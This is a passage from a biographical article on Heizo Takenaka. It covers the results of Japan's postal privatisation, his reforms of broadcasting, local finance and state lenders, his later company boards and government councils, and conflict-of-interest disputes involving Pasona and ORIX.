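| State in the holding company | More than one-third | 37.23% (September 2025) |
| Holding company in mail and counters | 100% | 100% (March 2026) |
| Holding company in the bank | None by October 2017 | 49.87% (September 2026) |
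| Holding company in the insurer | None by October 2017 | 49.8% (March 2026) |

Cargill and Scott warned in 2006 that politicians might change the plan during its long transition, which later happened. Cargill and Scott also thought a reversal unlikely, and no government has taken the companies back into full state ownership. The feared mass closures have not happened either. There were still 24,115 post offices in March 2026, though several hundred of them were temporarily shut, and the network now needs a subsidy.

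Reformers had wanted to move household savings from the state to private business, and the results are mixed. Postal deposits peaked at 260 trillion yen in March 2000 and stood at 186.1 trillion in March 2026. Japanese government bonds made up less than a fifth of Japan Post Bank's assets, but much of the money has gone abroad. The bank's largest investments were foreign bonds and funds that mainly buy them, and most of its small loan book was lending to national and local government.

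### The internal affairs ministry

On 31 October 2005 Takenaka succeeded Aso as minister for internal affairs and communications and kept responsibility for postal privatisation. The ministry also oversaw broadcasting, telecommunications and local government. He again turned to outside experts for proposals, but this time he had less than a year to act on them.

Takenaka's panel on broadcasting and telecommunications, led by Satoru Matsubara of Toyo University, reported in June 2006. It wanted the public broadcaster NHK to run fewer channels, tighten its governance and charge a lower licence fee, which households would have to pay by law. It also wanted to break up the telephone group NTT by abolishing its holding company. Later that month the government and ruling parties agreed to put off the NTT question until 2010, and the group stayed intact. Parliament strengthened NHK's board of governors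 in 2007 but did not make the fee compulsory.

In its report, Takenaka's panel treated NHK as a public broadcaster that needed reform. Some accounts say that he tried to privatise NHK and that Koizumi stopped him, but the report does not support the claim that he formally tried. He may have favoured privatisation himself.

Another of Takenaka's panels, on local government finance, proposed a simpler formula for central grants, based on population and area, and a bankruptcy procedure for local authorities. From fiscal 2007, the government applied a formula of this kind to part of the grants. That year parliament also passed a law that requires authorities in financial trouble to draw up recovery plans, rather than a procedure that could write off their debts.

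### The state lenders

Takenaka also worked on reforming eight state lenders, including the Development Bank of Japan, the successor to the bank where he had started his career. The council had agreed in 2002 to eventually halve their lending as a share of national output, but waited for private banks to recover from the bad-loan crisis. By Takenaka's figures, the eight lenders' share of bank lending had risen from 10.5 percent in fiscal 1989 to 15.9 percent in fiscal 2001.

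Members of the council set a strict test for keeping a state loan programme. It had to bring a clear public benefit, and its risks had to be so hard to judge that private banks would not lend enough. In October 2005 the council's working group held almost twelve hours of hearings and broadcast them online. The head of one lender said the organisation's survival was not essential, which made it harder for the heads of other lenders to defend their own organisations.

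Takenaka moved to the internal affairs ministry before the council had finished, and Kaoru Yosano took over as economic minister. Takenaka kept arguing for the reform, although his new ministry was responsible for one of the lenders. He wanted to merge most of what remained into a single institution and argued, from his time at a bank, that one lender could handle both small firms and international finance. The council largely adopted this approach on 29 November 2005. It also decided to privatise the Development Bank completely.

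According to Maekawa, who ran the office that prepared the reform, the eight lenders had 90.9 trillion yen in loans, and officials expected to remove about 60 trillion, far more than the target. But well over half of that reduction would stay in public hands, because 25 trillion belonged to a lender that would pass to local governments and another 11 trillion consisted of aid loans that would move to a different state agency.

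The new structure began in October 2008, when the Development Bank became a joint-stock company and the international lender joined the merged institution. After that year's financial crisis, later governments postponed the sale of the Development Bank's shares. In 2012 the government separated the international lender from the merged institution.

### Resignation from parliament

On 15 September 2006 Takenaka announced that he would give up his seat when Koizumi left office. The House of Councillors accepted his resignation on 28 September, just over two years into his six-year term. He said his role in politics had ended with the Koizumi cabinet.

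Critics attacked Takenaka for leaving so early after winning so many personal votes. Tomoyuki Kojima, dean of the Keio faculty where Takenaka had taught, agreed. In *Structural Reform of Knowledge through Structural Reform of the Economy*, Kojima (2006) wrote that resigning mid-term "betrays the public's trust" and that Takenaka owed people a sincere explanation. But he found the decision partly understandable. Takenaka had long argued that Japan needed experts who could move between policy research and government, and Kojima thought he had set an ideal example for students of policy, whatever they thought of his policies. Kojima's criticism is more striking than his praise because Takenaka was still a guest professor in his faculty.

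## Universities, company boards and government panels after 2006

Takenaka returned to Keio soon after leaving parliament. According to Keio University, he became a professor at its Global Security Research Institute and the institute's director in November 2006, and a professor at its Graduate School of Media Design in April 2008. He also became president of Academyhills, the Tokyo seminar centre, in December 2006. Keio made him professor emeritus in April 2016.

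Toyo University, a large private university in Tokyo, opened a Center for Global Innovation Studies in January 2016 with Takenaka as its head. The center was set up to study how globalisation might recover from its troubles at the time. In April 2017 the university reorganised one of its faculties and added a department of global innovation studies. Takenaka was a Toyo professor by November 2016, but it is unclear which faculty he belonged to or when he left.

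Toyo University's *変容する国際秩序* (The Changing International Order, 2017) records a symposium the centre held on 14 June 2017. Takenaka chaired a discussion between Robert Zoellick, a former president of the World Bank, and several Japanese business leaders, including Yoshihiko Miyauchi, senior chairman of the financial group ORIX, whose board Takenaka had joined two years earlier.

### Company boards

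Most of the starting dates below come from Forum Engineering's *Career summary* (2024). An outside director is a board member who does not work in the company's management and whose role is partly to supervise it.

| Organisation | Post | Start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Member of the board of trustees | September 2007 | Unclear; current in July 2024 |
| Pasona Group | Adviser, then chairman | 2007; August 2009 | Left in August 2022 |
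| ORIX | Outside director | June 2015 | Apparently left by July 2024 |
| SBI Holdings | Outside director | June 2016 | Left by June 2026 |
| Xica | Outside director | December 2020 | Unclear; current in July 2024 |
| Investcorp Japan | Non-executive chairman | March 2023 | Unclear; current in July 2024 |
| Forum Engineering | Adviser, then outside director | November 2023; July 2024 | Unclear since a takeover bid |

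Speaker biographies are a poor guide to which posts he still holds. LSTA's *Prof. Heizo TAKENAKA*, for example, describes him as an outside director of SBI Holdings, a financial group, but he is not among the eight outside directors listed in SBI's corporate governance report of 26 June 2026.

Forum Engineering, the second staffing business he joined, sends engineers to work at client companies. The American investment firm KKR then bid for it. In a filing of 27 January 2026, Forum Engineering called a shareholders' meeting for 25 February to vote on merging its shares into a much smaller number. Buyers often use this step after a takeover bid because it leaves the remaining small shareholders with fractions of a share, which they must give up for cash. New owners often change the board too. He may still have a seat there, but he has left the boards of the other three listed companies he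 joined.

### What Pasona does

Pasona's oldest business is supplying dispatched workers. It also recruits permanent staff for employers and takes over whole tasks, such as office administration, for companies and public bodies. In the year to May 2022, the last full financial year of Takenaka's chairmanship, the group had sales of 366.1 billion yen and an operating profit of 22.1 billion yen. Sales rose 9.4 percent, and Pasona's *2022年5月期 決算概要* (2022) (Summary of Results for the Year to May 2022) attributed the growth partly to outsourcing work from companies and the public sector. The group therefore had two interests in government policy, because labour law determined where it could send workers and public bodies were among its customers.

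Takenaka was Pasona's chairman but did not head its management. Pasona's *役員の異動に関するお知らせ* (2022) (Notice of Changes in Directors) lists him as director and chairman. Yasuyuki Nambu was the group's chief executive, president and representative director, the last being the position that carries the legal power to act for a Japanese company. As a director, Takenaka had a vote on the board and shared responsibility for its decisions for 13 years.

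The company announced on 19 July 2022 that he would leave the board at the shareholders' meeting on 19 August. It said only that the decision followed advice from its nomination and remuneration committee. The list of directors for the following year did not include a new chairman.

### The rules on dispatched workers

A 1985 law first allowed agencies in Japan to dispatch workers, but only in listed occupations that required particular skills, such as programming and interpreting. In 1999 parliament allowed agencies to send workers to any job the law did not prohibit, as Obuchi's Economic Strategy Council had recommended in February of that year. The law still barred dispatched workers from factories, construction sites, docks and security work. Clients could use dispatched workers in the newly opened jobs for no more than one year.

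Parliament changed the rules again in June 2003, with effect from 1 March 2004:

| | Before March 2004 | After March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work | Prohibited | Allowed for up to one year, and from March 2007 for up to three |
| Other jobs opened in 1999 | Up to one year | Up to three years |
| Construction, docks and security | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare drafted the 2003 bill, and its minister, Chikara Sakaguchi, was responsible for it in parliament. Takenaka was then in charge of economic policy and financial services, and neither post covered labour law. A separate government panel on regulatory reform, led by Miyauchi of ORIX, had pressed for dispatch work to be allowed in factories. The Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, whose work Takenaka organised, had expressed general support for more varied forms of employment.

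Critics often say that Takenaka deregulated dispatch work and then profited from it at the staffing company Pasona. It is well documented that he endorsed freer dispatch in 1999, belonged to the cabinet that submitted the 2003 bill, and joined Pasona less than a year after leaving office. But his move there does not show that he designed the 2003 changes or had the job in mind when the cabinet approved them. It is fair to hold him partly responsible for the policy, since ministers share responsibility for government bills, but Sakaguchi and the labour ministry were more directly involved.

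### Seats on later government councils

Shinzo Abe became prime minister for the second time in December 2012 and brought Takenaka back into policymaking. Takenaka sat as a private-sector member on several councils:

- the Industrial Competitiveness Council, which began work in January 2013
- the council on National Strategic Special Zones, which began in January 2014
- the Future Investment Council, which replaced the competitiveness council in September 2016
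- the Growth Strategy Council, which began in October 2020 under Abe's successor, Yoshihide Suga

LSTA also mentions a policy council under the next prime minister, Fumio Kishida.

The special zones council had the most direct influence on particular businesses. In a special zone, the government relaxes a national rule in one area, often to allow a particular kind of project. The prime minister chairs the council, so outside members can put a proposal to him in front of the ministers whose rules it would change.

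On 9 November 2016 the council dealt with zone plans and further deregulation in 38 minutes, according to a record compiled by the office of Taro Yamamoto, an opposition member of the House of Councillors. He used the record in a budget committee debate in March 2017. Abe, four cabinet ministers who belonged to the council and four private-sector members attended the November meeting, along with three more ministers, two mayors and a company president. The members can't have examined much detail in 38 minutes, so the preparatory work must have mattered a good deal.

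A working group did much of that work by questioning the ministries about their rules. Its chairman, the economist Tatsuo Hatta, was also a private-sector member of the council. In June 2017 the council was being criticised for approving a new veterinary faculty, because a friend of Abe's ran the organisation opening it. Takenaka joined Hatta and two others at an 82-minute evening press briefing to explain how the decision had been made. He chaired the Toyo symposium the next afternoon.

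Takenaka's own proposals are clearest in the Growth Strategy Council, where he submitted them under his name. In *成長戦略作成に向けて* (Towards a Growth Strategy, 2020), he first asked the council to review policies that the government had agreed but never carried out, or that had not worked. He repeatedly called for stronger competition policy. He also wanted a carbon price, tax relief for investment in intangible assets, and digital and green funds worth several trillion yen. In December 2020 he warned that the pandemic could leave companies with too much debt and banks with bad loans. He suggested setting up a body like the Industrial Revitalization Corporation of 2003.

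In November 2020 Takenaka asked the government to reform labour law together with corporate governance, including rules for settling dismissals with money. In October 2026 he was still publicly defending his proposal to end the division between regular employees and non-regular workers, such as part-time, fixed-term and dispatched workers (J-CAST News, 2026). He argued that excessive protection of regular employees had led companies to hire more non-regular workers, but said that employers should not be able to dismiss people at will.

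### The dispute over foreign household workers

Takenaka's company and government roles overlapped most on the issue of domestic help. In 2014 he and other private-sector members of the special zones council proposed admitting foreign household workers. Until then, Japan had admitted them only to work for certain foreigners, such as diplomats or highly skilled professionals.

The members submitted a paper to the council on 12 May 2014. A week later, the working group questioned labour and justice ministry officials about using household workers to help women work. Parliament passed the necessary change to the special zones law in July 2015, and the detailed order took effect on 1 September.

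Osaka Prefecture (2016) said that companies meeting the government's conditions would employ foreign workers full-time and send them to clean, cook or do other chores for households inside the zone. Families could not use the scheme to hire a worker directly. The prefecture hoped the scheme would make it easier for people with heavy domestic duties to take jobs, and expected the market for household services to grow considerably. The government approved Kanagawa's plan in December 2015, with a start planned for March 2016. Osaka hoped to begin in April, at first only in Osaka City.

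A Pasona subsidiary was later among the companies chosen to operate the scheme. Takenaka was chairman of Pasona throughout. When members of parliament questioned the arrangement, the government answered that the law did not exclude proposers. Takenaka has denied having any conflict of interest.

Some facts support his position. He was one of several proposers, the change needed an act of parliament, and Pasona had competitors in the scheme. He also does not appear among those present at three of the working group's hearings on household workers, in May 2014, July 2015 and October 2015, where officials and other experts were working out the details.

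The government's answer, however, deals only with whether the arrangement was legal. A person can have a conflict of interest without breaking any law if a public decision could benefit a company they help direct. The scheme gave the new business to companies rather than to individual workers or families, and a staffing group was well placed to compete for it. The council's involvement also went beyond the first proposal. The rules for companies employing the foreign workers went through the council before the prime minister adopted them, according to the working group's minutes of October 2015. It is unclear whether Takenaka took part in that discussion, but if he did, he was advising on rules that a company in his own group would have to follow.

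The council could also have made his business interests easier to see. Its minutes of November 2016 list him only as a professor at Toyo and professor emeritus at Keio, although he was then chairman of Pasona and a director of ORIX and SBI. They do list the Boston Consulting Group position of another private-sector member, Reiko Akiike. The government's summary of the June 2017 briefing again gives only his university titles. A reader of the minutes alone would have taken him for a full-time academic, although his company posts were public knowledge and the omission was hardly concealment.

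### The dispute over airport data

The second dispute concerns ORIX. Takenaka was a prominent supporter of concessions, in which the state keeps ownership of an asset such as an airport and sells a private company the right to run it and collect the fees. In April 2016, ten months after he joined ORIX's board, a group led by ORIX and the French company Vinci took over Kansai International Airport and Osaka's older Itami airport under a concession.

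Critics say that Takenaka received unpublished airport data through his government work while he was an ORIX director. This is unconfirmed, and he denies any conflict of interest. If the account is accurate, its significance would depend largely on which airports the data covered and whether ORIX was considering a bid for them at the time, because confidential traffic or cost figures could help a bidder decide how much to offer. Receiving the data would not alone show that he passed it on or that ORIX benefited, but it would have been a good reason for him to stay out of either the government's discussions or the company's.
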